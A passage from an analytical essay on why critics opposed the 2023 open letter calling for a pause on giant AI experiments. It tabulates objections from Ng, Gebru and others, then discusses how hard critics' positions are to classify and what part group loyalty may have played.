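| Governments should not halt technologies they don't understand | Ng | Side effects of a pause, views about government | Possibly nothing about AI itself |
| Extinction talk distracts from present harms | Gebru, Bender and colleagues, Myers West | Crowding out, weight given to present harms, catastrophe probability | Evidence that regulators deal with both |
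| The signatories want time to catch up | *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* | Trust, pause effect | A pause that also binds the companies behind OpenAI |
| Other dangers matter more | Survey respondents | Unclear | Depends on what the respondent meant |

Only the first objection is purely about the size of the risk. None of the critics said they would accept a large chance of extinction in return for AI's benefits, but this is only weak evidence that they had low thresholds for acceptable risk, because a critic who thinks the danger is negligible has no need to say how much would be too much.

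Several cases don't fit into a single row. Ng objected on probability, benefits and the effect of a pause, and any one of these objections might have been enough for him to oppose the letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter cited, also criticised it. She took existential risk seriously but disagreed about its source, because she thought AI could worsen existential dangers such as climate change without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

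Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were real risks, but thought the letter misdescribed each of them. Their position is also hard to classify, because if surveyed only on whether they were worried about AI, they would have given the same answer as the people they were criticising.

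Group loyalty could make any of these explanations less reliable. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel over the letter as an early sign of an identity-based conflict between people concerned about AI's existing social effects and people concerned about its future dangers. If so, some critics may have opposed the letter because of who wrote it, and some signatories may have signed because they admired the prominent people listed first, with both finding their reasons afterwards.
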